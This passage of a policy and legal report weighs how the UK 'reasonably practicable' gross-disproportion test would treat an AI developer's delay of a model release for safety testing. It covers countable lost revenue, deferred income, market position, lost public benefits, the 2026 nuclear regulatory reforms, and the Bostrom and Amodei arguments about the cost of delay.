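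It matters that the company subtracts these savings from the cost and does not add them to the safety benefit, because the disproportion factor multiplies only the safety benefit. Suppose a measure costs £10 million, saves the company an expected £1 million in damage and prevents injuries worth £500,000. At a factor of 10, which UKOPA recommends to pipeline companies that have no figure of their own, the two methods give opposite answers:

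| Treatment of the £1 million saving | Cost | Most that the company must spend | Must it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted from the cost | £9 million | 10 × £0.5 million = £5 million | No |
| Added to the safety benefit | £10 million | 10 × £1.5 million = £15 million | Yes |

HSE's draft prescribes the first method. It notes that some companies use the second for the cost of rebuilding a plant, and that this can bias the result in favour of safety.

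The rule that regulators ignore a duty-holder's wealth can work against small companies. A start-up that would earn £1 million during a delay can count only about £1 million, even if losing that income would put it out of business. However, ONR says that difficulties in setting priorities, or in having the means to carry out a measure, can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble".

### An invented eight-week delay

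In a hypothetical example, a developer expects a new model to earn a margin (revenue minus the cost of running the model for customers) of £100 million a week. It delays the release by eight weeks to finish testing a safeguard against biological misuse. The release would have been delayed by three weeks anyway because the computers needed to serve customers were not ready. Meanwhile, the developer keeps selling its old model, and those sales replace a fifth of the margin the new one would have earned.

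| Step | Calculation | Countable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the whole delay | 8 × £100 million | £800 million |
| Remove the three weeks needed anyway | 5 × £100 million | £500 million |
| Subtract what the old model earns in the other five weeks | £500 million − (5 × £20 million) | £400 million |

The developer may therefore count half of the £800 million it might first have claimed. It must count lost margin, not lost revenue, because during the delay it saves the cost of serving customers it does not yet have. If the £100 million margin were £160 million in revenue minus £60 million in computing costs, a claim based on revenue would start at £1.28 billion.

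The £400 million is provisional. The developer could add the direct cost of the work, such as £10 million for staff and outside experts. It would have to subtract any expected saving, such as £15 million from a lower chance of an emergency withdrawal, bringing the total to £395 million. A regulator could also ask whether the developer could have done some of the testing while it waited for the computers. If it could have done two of the five weeks' testing then, the safeguard would account for only three weeks of the delay, and the £400 million would fall to £240 million.

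### Income that arrives later

All these figures are based on the assumption that the developer never recovers the missing income. HSE's draft says that a sacrifice implies a "non-recoverable cost", and it distinguishes postponed production from lost production.

Its example is an offshore platform that stops production while engineers install a safety measure. The oil or gas stays in the field and the company can sell it later, so the company should not count its full value as lost. The company may count "interest" on the postponed income, the cost of running the platform during the installation, and any increase in running costs at the end of the platform's life.

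The draft applies this rule where the life of the plant depends on operating time, not the calendar. An oil field closes when the oil runs out, so a month's pause delays its closure by a month. If a power station must close on a fixed date, a month's pause permanently loses it a month's electricity sales.

An AI model could fall into either group. It does not run out or wear out, but its sales decline when something better replaces it. If the developer's next model or a rival's will replace it on a fixed date, the developer permanently loses five weeks of sales, worth £400 million. If the next model is also delayed by five weeks and no rival intervenes, the sales period starts and ends five weeks later, and most of the income is only deferred. Evidence about customers and competitors is needed to determine which case applies.

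Suppose the developer recovers the entire £400 million, but a year late. At HSE's discount rate for costs, 3.5 per cent a year, the lost interest is £14 million. If keeping a launch team and reserved computers idle also costs £4 million a week, five weeks add £20 million. The countable loss is then £34 million, less than a tenth of the original £400 million.

Often the developer would recover only part of the income. The countable loss is then

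permanent loss + interest on deferred income + extra running costs

Leaving out the running costs, and assuming that the deferred part arrives a year late, the £400 million changes as follows:

| Share of the income that the developer recovers | Permanent loss | Interest at 3.5 per cent | Countable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £400 million | £0 | £400 million |
| Half | £200 million | £7 million | £207 million |
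| Nine-tenths | £40 million | £12.6 million | £52.6 million |
| All | £0 | £14 million | £14 million |

The right interest rate is open to argument. HSE's draft sets 3.5 per cent as the minimum for discounting future costs, so a developer could propose a higher rate. ORR wanted a railway company's analysis to reflect what the company actually pays to borrow, and used 6 per cent in its worked example. At 6 per cent, a year's interest on £400 million would be £24 million. Even if the developer's investors demanded 15 per cent, it would be only £60 million. The share of the income that the developer recovers matters much more than the rate.

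The deferral rule has less support than the other rules. Rushton's summary lists lost production without mentioning the rule, and neither ONR's guide nor ORR's includes it. A developer could argue that HSE dropped it after the consultation. But ordinary accounting leads to the same result. If the developer sets out its expected monthly income with and without the delay, and discounts both to today's value, any postponed income appears in both versions and differs only by the interest. A company that counted this income as lost while still expecting to receive it would overstate its costs under any version of the rules.

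### Lost market position

A developer may also permanently lose customers because of a delay. In the invented example, 2 per cent of the new model's expected customers might sign up with a rival during the five weeks and stay there. If they would have brought in £2 million of margin a week for another year, the developer loses a further £104 million. The developer might also claim that investors now doubt its technical lead and that its shares have fallen. The question is whether any of these losses is a sacrifice that the safety measure demands, or the loss of an advantage of the activity that the duty-holder must leave out.

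The case for counting the developer's own losses begins with lost profit. When regulators count the profit that a power station loses during an outage, they accept a forgone gain as a cost. A subscription lost in week six is the same kind of loss as one lost in week five. The developer bears the loss itself, and the delay causes it. It would be arbitrary to stop counting on the day of release when the consequences of the delay continue. For physical plant, HSE's draft allows a company to count production losses that continue after it has installed the measure.

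The case against counting these losses is that market position is relative. ONR holds every duty-holder to the same standard, and if all developers had to test the same safeguard, all would be late and none would lose its place. On this argument, a developer loses its place because a rival skipped the test or finished it earlier, so the loss is not a cost of the test itself. Counting the loss in the first case would let the least careful company lower the standard for everyone else, and in the second it would let the developer use its own slowness as an excuse.

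This argument is weaker when the rival is abroad and no British regulator can make it run the test. The loss is then real, and equal enforcement within Britain would not prevent it. But counting it could still lower the standard, because a British developer could almost always find a foreign competitor subject to looser rules.

A developer that counts the customers it would lose through delay should also count those it would lose through an accident, because leaving them out would bias the comparison against the safeguard. HSE's draft lists reputation, share price, customer base and market share as things a company may lose after a major accident. It says that HSE would not require a company to consider these losses, although they often influence decisions to invest in safer technology. In the invented case, suppose the safeguard lowers the chance of a serious incident by 2 percentage points,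 and such an incident would cost the developer £5 billion in lost business. The expected saving is £100 million, which cancels nearly all of the £104 million.

No guidance or court decision settles whether the developer's own losses count. Neither *Edwards* nor *Baker* involved lost customers, and in January 2026 UKOPA still found no authoritative guidance on which factors count. ORR mentioned "commercial" and "strategic" factors separately from the test, but only as reasons a company might take a measure the law did not require.

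On the most defensible reading, the developer may count the margin it loses on customers who demonstrably leave because of the delay, since this is lost profit in the sense that ONR already accepts. It should not also count a fall in its share price. A share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so adding the fall to the lost margin would count the same money twice. A general claim to have lost its lead should not count until the developer can show which sales it expects to lose as a result. A court could still exclude even the margin lost on departing customers.

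### Inflated forecasts

Defenders of the strict view object that the developer produces these figures itself and gains from making them large. The regulator can check an existing power station's claim against its past output and the price of electricity, but a new AI model has no past sales to check against. In the eight-week example, every £10 million the developer adds to its weekly forecast raises the countable loss by £50 million, if the old model's earnings stay the same. Rushton's slides for the pipeline industry include a joke by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, that risk data can be manipulated to support any conclusion, and the same is true of a sales forecast.

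ONR answers that companies must represent their costs fairly and not inflate them. HSE asks for realistic costs in major-hazard cases, and under its 2004 draft inspectors are to challenge any that look "extraneous or excessive". An instruction to be fair does not by itself prevent exaggeration, but the developer also bears the burden of proof, so if it cannot justify its forecast, it has not shown gross disproportion.

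Regulators also expect a sensitivity analysis, in which the company changes its uncertain assumptions and checks whether the result still holds. According to HSE's draft, some inputs may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more, so a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to refuse the measure, unless the company has already used the most cautious value. In the draft's example, preventing an explosion at a chemical plant would be worth £8,200 over the plant's life, so a disproportion factor of 10 sets the limit at about £82,000. With a threefold uncertainty, a cost of £200,000 would still not be a compelling reason to refuse, because it is only about 2.4 times the limit.

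ORR told companies to add an allowance for "optimism bias" to the cost of a scheme, because people who promote projects tend to underestimate what they will cost. Applying this common correction to an AI delay could make the estimate worse, because a developer's optimistic sales forecast already makes the delay look more expensive. A regulator would need to reduce the forecast instead.

The regulator would also need staff who could tell whether a forecast was reasonable. For *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, a review commissioned by ONR, Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) interviewed inspectors and nuclear companies. They thought highly of ONR as a safety regulator, but suggested that it could learn more about the costs its decisions impose and take economic advice on some issues. A new regulator of AI developers would probably have more difficulty with this than ONR, which is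 established and regulates a small number of familiar sites.

The regulator could check the forecast fairly easily against the developer's internal budget from before the dispute about the safeguard began, and against the sales of its previous models in their first weeks. Forecasts that the developer gave to investors would be less reliable, because it has reason to exaggerate those too. After the release, the regulator could compare the forecast with actual sales, and trust the developer's next forecast less if this one was far too high.

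The objection is therefore a much better reason to examine the developer's figures closely than to exclude them. Companies also estimate the probability of accidents for the other side of the comparison, and they gain from making those estimates low. Regulators respond by testing the estimates and requiring cautious assumptions, and they could treat lost revenue the same way.

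## The view that benefits lost to the public count too

On the broadest view, the sacrifice includes losses to anyone, not only the duty-holder, when a precaution delays or restricts an activity. Harm to a patient who receives a treatment a year late would count, as would a business's slower growth. Supporters have no leading case that applies this view to the 1974 Act. They rely on a definition from the armed forces, an imprecise word in Asquith's judgment, the law of negligence and a reform of nuclear regulation that the government promised in 2026.

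### Defence capability and "trouble"

The official definition closest to the broad view comes from the Ministry of Defence (MOD). MOD's *Journey to ALARP*, a set of slides for people who manage the safety of military equipment, defines a risk as ALARP when the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That cost includes "the loss of defence capability" as well as money and other resources. The slides date from about 2019, and MOD may have reworded the definition since.

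One example in the slides is an accident that would kill two people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The equipment has 20 years of service left. At £2 million a death, preventing the accident is worth £4,000 a year, or £80,000 in all. The example multiplies this by a disproportion factor of 10, 6, 4, 2 or 1, depending on the class of risk. The second class has a factor of 6, so the ministry should spend up to £480,000 on a risk in that class. Suppose, in an extension invented here, that a speed limit on the vehicle would prevent the accident. The limit costs £50,000 to introduce and makes the vehicle less useful in combat, a loss the ministry values at £600,000. If only the £50,000 counts, the ministry must impose the limit. If the lost capability counts too, the total of £650,000 exceeds the £480,000 maximum and the ministry may refuse.

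The ministry's procedure considers such limits in a separate step. The people responsible first ask whether the risk is tolerable and ALARP with the equipment at full capability, and then whether a restriction would make it so. If the answer to both is no, the activity stops, unless stopping it would present a greater risk "to safety or national security" than continuing. The activity can continue while those exceptional circumstances last, but the operator must start looking for safety improvements. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a capability restriction would be a restricted release.

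The definition supports the broad view less than it first appears to, because the same slides describe the sacrifice as the one the duty-holder incurs. Here the duty-holder is the armed forces. Defending the country is the ministry's job, so a slower vehicle is a loss to the ministry itself, as a month without electricity sales is to a power company. A private AI developer doesn't bear its users' losses in this way. The definition is therefore consistent with the middle view, under which duty-holders count only their own losses.

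The word "trouble" could be read more broadly. Asquith described the sacrifice as "money, time or trouble", and Fingleton reports that regulators have sometimes used "trouble" to judge, for example, whether a nuclear plant should continue to operate. If the trouble of closing a plant includes the trouble its customers would have without electricity, then the trouble of delaying a model might include what patients lose. But Fingleton makes this remark in passing, without naming a plant or a decision, and accepts in the same sentence that the ALARP principle does not explicitly include wider benefits to society. His proposed wording for the law also lists lost activities separately from "cost, time and difficulty", which he would probably not have needed to do if "trouble" already covered them.

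### The value of an activity in negligence

Courts openly weigh the value of an activity when deciding negligence claims, which allege a failure to take reasonable care. Asquith did so in *Daborn v Bath Tramways* (1946), three years before *Edwards*. A bus had hit a wartime ambulance that was turning across the road. The ambulance's steering wheel was on the left, which made it hard for its driver to see or signal to traffic behind her. The Court of Appeal held that she had not been negligent, because the country was short of ambulances and had to use the vehicles it had. Asquith said that the importance of the purpose could justify an abnormal risk. He observed that if every train in the country kept to five miles an hour, there would be fewer accidents, but national life would slow down intolerably.

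This argument about the losses caused by delay comes from Asquith, the judge whose words define the reasonably practicable test. A supporter of the broad view could say that he had the same considerations in mind when he gave judgment in *Edwards* in 1949. An opponent could reply that Asquith mentioned the value of an activity when he thought it relevant, and in *Edwards* he mentioned only the owner's money, time and trouble. Neither inference is strong, since nobody in *Edwards* raised the point.

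In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), firemen went to rescue a woman trapped under a heavy vehicle. The lorry designed to carry their lifting jack was out, so they took another that had no way to secure the jack. When the driver braked, the jack moved and injured one of the firemen, who lost his claim. Lord Justice Denning said the fireman would have won if the same thing had happened in a commercial business without an emergency, because making a profit is a very different purpose from saving life or limb.

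Denning's distinction reverses the middle view. Under the regulators' rules, an AI developer could count its lost subscriptions as a cost, but not a patient's lost treatment. In negligence, the lost treatment would be a better justification for taking a risk than the lost subscriptions.

*Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003) is the case most like withholding a model. A young man dived into the shallow water of a lake in a public park, hit his head on the bottom and was paralysed. The council had put up warning signs and had planned to plant over the lake's beaches to keep swimmers out. The House of Lords rejected his claim. Lord Hoffmann said that a court should consider the likelihood and seriousness of an injury, the cost of preventing it and the social value of the activity. Closing the beaches would have cost the council little, but it would have taken a harmless pleasure from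 the many visitors who used them safely. Hoffmann treated that loss as a reason not to require the closure.

Parliament put the principle into section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales. A court may consider whether requiring a precaution might "prevent a desirable activity from being undertaken at all", to a particular extent or in a particular way, or might discourage people from taking on roles connected with such an activity. The section covers claims for breach of statutory duty as well as negligence, so supporters of the broad view can argue that Parliament accepted that the principle can apply to statutory duties.

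However, the duty under the 1974 Act differs from negligence. Someone who sues in negligence must have suffered harm and must prove that the defendant acted unreasonably. An employer can breach the 1974 Act by exposing people to a risk, even if nobody is hurt, and must prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The comparison under the 1974 Act also starts out weighted in favour of safety, whereas negligence uses an ordinary balance. Section 1 of the 2006 Act concerns civil claims, but a breach of the 1974 Act is a crime. Nobody can sue for a breach of the 1974 Act's general duties, and since 2013 a breach of regulations made under it has usually given no right to sue either, so section 1 has almost nothing to apply to here.

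One decision did apply some of the reasoning in *Tomlinson* to the 1974 Act. In 2005 a winter swimming club on Hampstead Heath challenged the City of London Corporation's refusal to let its members swim in a pond without a lifeguard. The Corporation feared prosecution under the Act. The High Court held that it would not commit an offence merely by allowing the swimming, because adults who understood the danger had chosen to take the risk. That reasoning depends more on the swimmers' freedom to choose than on the value of swimming. It would help a developer whose model endangered only the people who decided to use it, but not one whose model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the likely victims would not have chosen the risk.

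### Recommendation 8

Fingleton's review proposed bringing the language of the 2006 Act into health and safety law. Recommendation 8 would replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate. The new test would take account of the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm and how badly, the "cost, time and difficulty" of the measure, and any guidance from the minister or the regulator. The last factor is whether the measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place" at all, to a particular extent or in a particular way.

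The overlap in wording is too close to be a coincidence, but the two provisions would work differently:

| | Compensation Act 2006, section 1 | Recommendation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Civil claims | The duty under the 1974 Act |
| Who applies it first | A judge, after the event | The duty-holder, before acting |
| Is the lost activity a compulsory factor? | No, the court "may" consider it | Yes |
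| Can the court or duty-holder consider whether people will be put off helping? | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Can government guide the decision? | Not mentioned | Yes, through policy guidance |

The most important difference for an AI developer is that Recommendation 8 would let the duty-holder cite the value of its activity in its own safety case. The words "to a particular extent, or in a particular way" would cover a restricted release, and a delay arguably prevents the activity while it lasts. The recommendation does not define "desirable". A company will nearly always think its own product desirable, so a regulator would need guidance on whose opinion counts. A minister could supply that guidance under the factor on policy guidance.

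Nail reads Recommendation 8 as an attempt to give effect to Lord Mance's remark in *Baker* that gross disproportion was an unjustified gloss. That explains only part of the recommendation, which would both remove the extra weight given to safety and add new considerations to the other side. Lord Mance objected to the extra weight, which a court could remove without adding anything.

Elsewhere in the review, Fingleton calculates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, the power station under construction in Somerset, would generate about 12 terawatt hours a year. By replacing gas, it could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions annually, which would benefit health as well as the climate. He says that regulators cannot take these benefits into account in individual decisions, and that government should do so when it decides what level of risk is tolerable and clarifies what counts as disproportionate.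 Ministers would then consider the benefits of nuclear power once and express the result as a general rule. But under the last factor in Recommendation 8, every duty-holder could raise them again whenever it considered a safety measure such as a new valve. The review doesn't explain how the two approaches fit together.

The review's examples also give little support to the last factor. During the assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, some inspectors questioned how high a crane could safely lift spent fuel, and one option they put forward would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. In another case, the designers added expensive filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. These are good examples of waste, but they show people applying the test badly, because the existing test should have excluded both. Fingleton himself calls the alternatives to the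 original crane arrangement "grossly disproportionate". To show that the test leaves out something important, the review would need an example of a measure that cost the company little and was valuable for safety, but imposed large losses on the public.

A better argument for the factor concerns delay. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce publishes Interim Report on UK nuclear regulatory system*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the taskforce's interim report found that decisions did not adequately consider the indirect costs of regulatory delay. Inspectors lose nothing by spending an extra year assessing a reactor, but the country burns gas in the meantime. The final review asks companies to use cost-benefit analysis more and to include the potential impact of significant delays. AI developers and their customers would have the same complaint about a regulator that could extend a model's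 testing without losing anything itself.

### What the government promised, and what had arrived by December 2026

In March 2026, the UK government responded by promising regulations to clarify proportionality, "having regard to" Fingleton's suggested changes, which leaves it free to reject any of his six factors. He had suggested abandoning the gross disproportion test, but the government said that the term has no definition in law and that it would provide one. The response also states the test backwards, describing a measure as necessary provided that its benefit is not grossly disproportionate to its cost. Read literally, that would excuse companies from the precautions whose benefits most exceed their costs.

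The government also relied on a different section of the 1974 Act. Fingleton had cited section 50, which mainly concerns the procedure for making regulations. The government cited section 15, which contains the power to make them and lets ministers modify the Act's general duties for a specified class of case. Ministers could therefore change the test for nuclear sites without changing it for other employers.

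The government also said it would legislate to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth, which ONR currently regards as outside its powers. This would address part of what supporters of the broad view object to, but it would change only what the regulator may consider. The developer's or operator's own duty would still come from the 1974 Act. Depending on the drafting, ONR might be able to consider these matters only when deciding how strictly to enforce the law, or also when judging whether a company has complied.

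The government planned to consult industry and trade unions on the definition by summer 2026 and settle the changes by the end of the year. An expert panel was to report by June on how the nuclear industry should apply the tolerability of risk. Its questions included whether HSE's framework adequately balances nuclear risks "against the benefits from nuclear technologies", and whether ministers should tell ONR to treat risks in the broadly acceptable region as ALARP unless there were compelling reasons not to.

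These dates slipped. The government had planned the first meeting of a separate panel overseeing the reforms for June, but held it in July. ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) reports that the nuclear minister, Lord Vallance, said all the reforms were progressing. By the end of September the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. Neither those definitions nor the regulations on proportionality appear to have arrived by early December. Bradstock's *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (2026), published on 21 November, still gave the end of 2027 as the target for the whole programme and listed delay as a concern.

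ONR's own guidance changed faster because it needed no new law. In September ONR published a policy on "relevant good practice", the established standards against which inspectors compare a company's precautions. According to ONR's announcement, the policy describes good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and lets inspectors draw on industries other than nuclear. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR had also revised its guidance on safety cases. ONR's consultation on the Safety Assessment Principles, which contain the numerical targets for risk, ran from 27 July to 18 September. The final version was due in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

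While they wait for the law, companies and regulators are using the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. That document restates the 1974 Act's duty without changing it.

None of this applies to AI. The panel's terms rule out any change to HSE's framework or to the risk boundaries that regulators use in other industries. According to the response, the definition is meant to help employers in the nuclear industry, and a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website also refers to proportionality "in nuclear". Fingleton's version might have applied more widely, because he listed HSE among those responsible and wanted it to rewrite its general guidance. As things stand, if another regulator applied the 1974 Act to an AI developer, it would use the old test. The reform is relevant to AI as a precedent, because it shows that ministers who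 wanted a safety regulator to weigh growth and national security thought they needed an Act of Parliament to allow it.

### Objections to the reform

The government has promised that the new definition will not reduce the protection of workers or the public, but this is hard to reconcile with Recommendation 8 as written. If a company only had to take proportionate precautions, it could refuse some that a disproportion factor of 10 now requires, such as the £1 million measure in the earlier explosion example. It would have a stronger case for refusing if the precaution also harmed a desirable activity. The new definition can change what companies must do only by making some precautions optional, which would leave somebody with less protection.

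Fingleton would answer that the sector spends heavily on precautions that protect nobody, and that simpler procedures would leave more attention for real dangers. He expects safety to improve overall. But it could improve across the country without improving for people who live near a particular site. The definition could also be drafted to stop only the wasteful precautions, for instance by keeping a high disproportion factor for serious risks. It would then do little to support the broad view, whose purpose is to let a company decline some precautions that do protect people.

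Critics also worry about the regulator's independence. The Prime Minister's letter to the nuclear sector in November 2025 told regulators to be "active enablers of progress" while keeping their individual decisions independent. Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* criticises this pair of instructions, though the think tank welcomes other parts of the review. An inspector who wants to refuse permission for a reactor can act independently only by disappointing ministers who asked for progress. In November 2026 a new forum of nuclear chief executives answered the Chancellor's call for a change of culture with a joint letter, the first such reply from regulators and companies together. According to nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026), the letter warned of "an energy security gap" and weaker defence without urgent reform. The warning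 may be correct, but the companies that signed the letter would gain from looser rules and will one day need ONR to judge their safety cases.

A more fundamental criticism is that the benefits may be smaller than ministers assume. In a briefing included in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), the academics Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suspect that a less visible aim is to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines, at a cost of more than £5 billion a year. Both are long-standing critics of nuclear power, and their view of the alternatives is disputed, but they are right that benefits have to be measured against the alternatives. If a safety measure delays a reactor by a year, the public loses the difference between that reactor and whatever would have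 supplied the electricity instead. Fingleton's figure of 4.8 million tonnes of carbon rests on the assumption that the replacement is always gas. Similarly, an estimate of what patients lose when a developer delays a model would have to subtract what older models, rival models and ordinary doctors would do for them.

Not all safety engineers oppose the reform. Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*, a comment by a specialist in nuclear control systems, found that the interim report made some valid points. A witness who gave evidence on the review to a UK parliamentary committee described its purpose modestly, as getting developers to use cost-benefit analysis proportionately and encouraging organisations to take more risk "within the law". Both aims are compatible with any of the three views about which losses count.

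### The moral case against delay

For AI, much of the support for the broad view comes from an argument unrelated to British law. If a new technology would save lives, a precaution that delays it lets people die whom the technology would have saved. The investor Marc Andreessen makes this argument bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling such preventable deaths a form of murder.

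Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described the possible gains in more detail in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that people alone would make in 50 to 100. His examples include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancers and doubling the human lifespan. He thought poorer countries' economies might be able to grow by 20 per cent a year, though he called that a dream scenario. But he presented these hopes as a reason to take the risks seriously, because he thought they were the only obstacle to such a future. Like Andreessen, he has a commercial interest in the subject.

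The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the underlying argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He started from the view that an action is right if it produces the most total wellbeing, counting everyone who might ever live. The stars in our local group of galaxies could support an enormous population, but their energy is going unused. Even on his cautious estimate, with ten billion people around each star, every second of delay in settling space loses the potential for about a hundred trillion human lives. On these figures, speed seems to matter more than almost anything else.

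Bostrom concluded the opposite, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay only a small part of it. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up less than 1 per cent of the time available. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who accepts the total view should care far more about safety than speed, and would have no reason to object to a few months of testing that noticeably reduced that risk.

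The result changes if only people alive today count, because they cannot wait ten million years. Bostrom took up this version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when it would be best for existing people to develop AI far more capable than any human. He compares doing so to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In a simple version of his model, people have about 40 years left to live without the technology. With it, they would stay as healthy as young adults and could expect to live about 1,400 years. Going ahead then increases life expectancy if

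(1 − chance of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any chance of catastrophe below about 97 per cent. Few people would accept a gamble like that, and the number depends entirely on the assumption that the technology would nearly abolish ageing.

How long a delay is acceptable depends heavily on whether future people count as well as existing ones, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that the technology would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million existing people on average, which would justify a delay of 80 ÷ 60 years, or about 16 months. Under Bostrom's 2003 argument, which also counts future people, the same reduction would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Even if only existing people count, the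 acceptable delay would be much longer than 16 months for a single model that would prevent only a small fraction of deaths.

In the later paper, when Bostrom accounts for safety improving with more work, the best course in many versions of his model is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. This report concerns the same kind of delay, between building a model and releasing it. The most careful case for speed therefore supports some such delays, provided there is reason to think that each extra month still improves safety enough.

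### In the test, or elsewhere in the decision

These writers consider what would be best for humanity, whereas the reasonably practicable test concerns what one duty-holder owes to the people it endangers. Their arguments can be right about the first without settling what the test requires. The arguments do show that somebody should weigh the lives lost through delay before the law requires a delay, because a death from an untreated disease is as real as a death in an accident.

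Counting those lives as a cost in the test would not give them equal weight. Suppose a three-month delay would prevent 3 expected deaths from misuse, but 20 patients would die because a treatment came late. Suppose also that each death is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10.

| How the 20 patients enter the comparison | Loss counted as a cost | Most that the duty-holder must sacrifice | Must it delay? |
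|---|---|---|---|
| As a cost of the delay | £40 million | 10 × £6 million = £60 million | Yes |
| As deaths to set against the 3 prevented | None | Nothing, because the delay causes 17 more deaths than it prevents | No |

If the deaths of patients treated late count as a cost, the test still requires a delay that kills more people than it saves, because the disproportion factor multiplies only the deaths from misuse. A supporter of the broad view who cares about lives should prefer the second method, which treats late treatment as a risk that the delay creates. That method would also exclude lost growth and national advantage, which are not deaths or injuries. This narrower version of the view has some support in Denning's distinction between profit and saving life, and it avoids having to price a country's lead in technology.

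A defender of the strict view could still object that the two groups have different claims on the developer. People who might die in an attack are entitled not to have the developer expose them to that danger, whereas the patients have no right to the model. The developer could lawfully cancel it because it was unprofitable, however many patients suffered. English law does not usually require anyone to rescue a stranger. It would be odd if a developer could ignore these patients when making commercial decisions but cite them as a reason to refuse a safety measure.

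The objection works well against the developer but less well against the state. When a regulator orders a delay, patients lose the treatment because of a public decision, and they can reasonably ask the government to consider them first. This is more a reason to change what the regulator may weigh, as the government plans to do for ONR, than to widen what counts as the developer's "sacrifice".

Suppose a developer has not finished testing a safeguard, but its model could help doctors during an epidemic. If Recommendation 8 applied to AI, the developer could argue that waiting would prevent a desirable activity and that it therefore had no duty to finish the tests first. If a regulator instead had ONR's promised power and used it only in enforcement, the developer would still be in breach, but the regulator could allow the release, attach conditions and publish its reasons. The permission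 would lapse when the emergency ended, as the MOD's exception does, and a rival that could not point to an epidemic could not rely on it.

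## Whether a delay is a safety measure or a decision not to run the activity

People who dispute which losses count assume that delaying a model is a precaution, like fitting a valve, but it could instead be a decision not to carry on an activity for the time being. The test compares a precaution's costs with the risk, but it may not cover a decision not to carry on an activity, because HSE leaves such decisions to government.

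Whether a delay is a precaution or a decision not to run the activity matters most on the strict view. If it is a precaution, the test will nearly always require it, because its direct cost is small. Otherwise, ministers must decide. On the middle view, the developer can count its lost profit only if the delay is a precaution. The distinction matters least on the broad view, since the loss would count either way under Fingleton's proposed wording.

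### Why stopping is not an ordinary measure

Stopping an activity removes all the risk it creates, which a valve or filter can rarely do. If duty-holders had to consider every possible measure, stopping would always be on the list and would always reduce that risk the most.

Suppose two workshops have taken every other reasonable precaution, and each still exposes people to a risk valued at £200,000 a year. At a disproportion factor of 10, each must accept a sacrifice of up to £2 million a year to remove it. One workshop makes £1.5 million a year in profit and the other makes £3 million. If lost profit counts as a cost of closing, the less profitable workshop must close and the other may stay open, although they are equally dangerous. If lost profit does not count, closing costs very little and both must close. British regulators normally let a lawful business carry on if its risks are tolerable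 and it has taken the reasonably practicable precautions, rather than apply either rule.

The wording of the 1974 Act fits this practice. Section 3 requires an employer to conduct its undertaking "in such a way" that it does not expose the public to risk, so far as is reasonably practicable. The section governs how the employer runs its undertaking and assumes that there is one. Section 22 deals separately with stopping an activity. Even if the employer has broken no law, an inspector can prohibit an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury until the problem is fixed.

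However, a rule that stopping never counts as a safety measure would also fail, because almost every precaution stops something. A speed limit stops people driving fast, a filter stops a model answering some questions, and replacing valves can stop a factory for a month. Under that rule, a developer could avoid any unwelcome delay by calling it a decision not to run the activity. Regulators would therefore need a way to distinguish a pause that is part of a precaution from a decision not to run the activity.

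### Four ways to draw the line

A condition for ending a pause is a better sign of a precaution than a fixed end date, provided that the developer can realistically meet the condition. A regulator could use a date to distinguish a temporary pause, like a power station outage after which the station sells electricity again, from withholding a model indefinitely. A date is easy to check, but it does not show that anyone will be safer, because a developer could do nothing for eight weeks and then release the same dangerous model. A developer that promises to release its model once a safeguard passes a particular test has set no date, but its pause has a clear safety purpose. A promise to wait until the model is perfectly safe amounts to withholding it.

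ONR also does not generally accept a temporary rise in risk merely because it is short. The owner of an ageing plant may sometimes refuse an improvement because the plant will soon close, but ONR expects the closing date to be irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not justify refusing a safeguard by arguing that a newer model would probably replace the current one soon.

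A delay should count as a safety measure only if the developer uses it for protective work, so eight idle weeks do not qualify. HSE's 2004 draft applies much the same rule to shutdowns. The work must also require the delay. If the developer could test a safeguard just as well after release, with no extra danger to anyone, the delay adds nothing to the precaution.

A delay can reduce harm even if the developer does little during it. For example, a developer might give hospitals and software companies a month to repair their systems before criminals can use its model. Under ONR's rule on sacrifices outside the undertaking, the hospitals' repair bills would not count as a cost. The reduction in risk would presumably still count in favour of the delay, because the developer controls when the danger begins.

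A regulator could also ask whether the activity continues in a reduced form, as driving does under a speed limit. The answer depends on what counts as the activity. If it is "selling AI models", a developer that delays one model is still running the activity, because it still sells its older ones. If it is "selling this model to the public", even a release to thousands of vetted users looks like stopping the activity.

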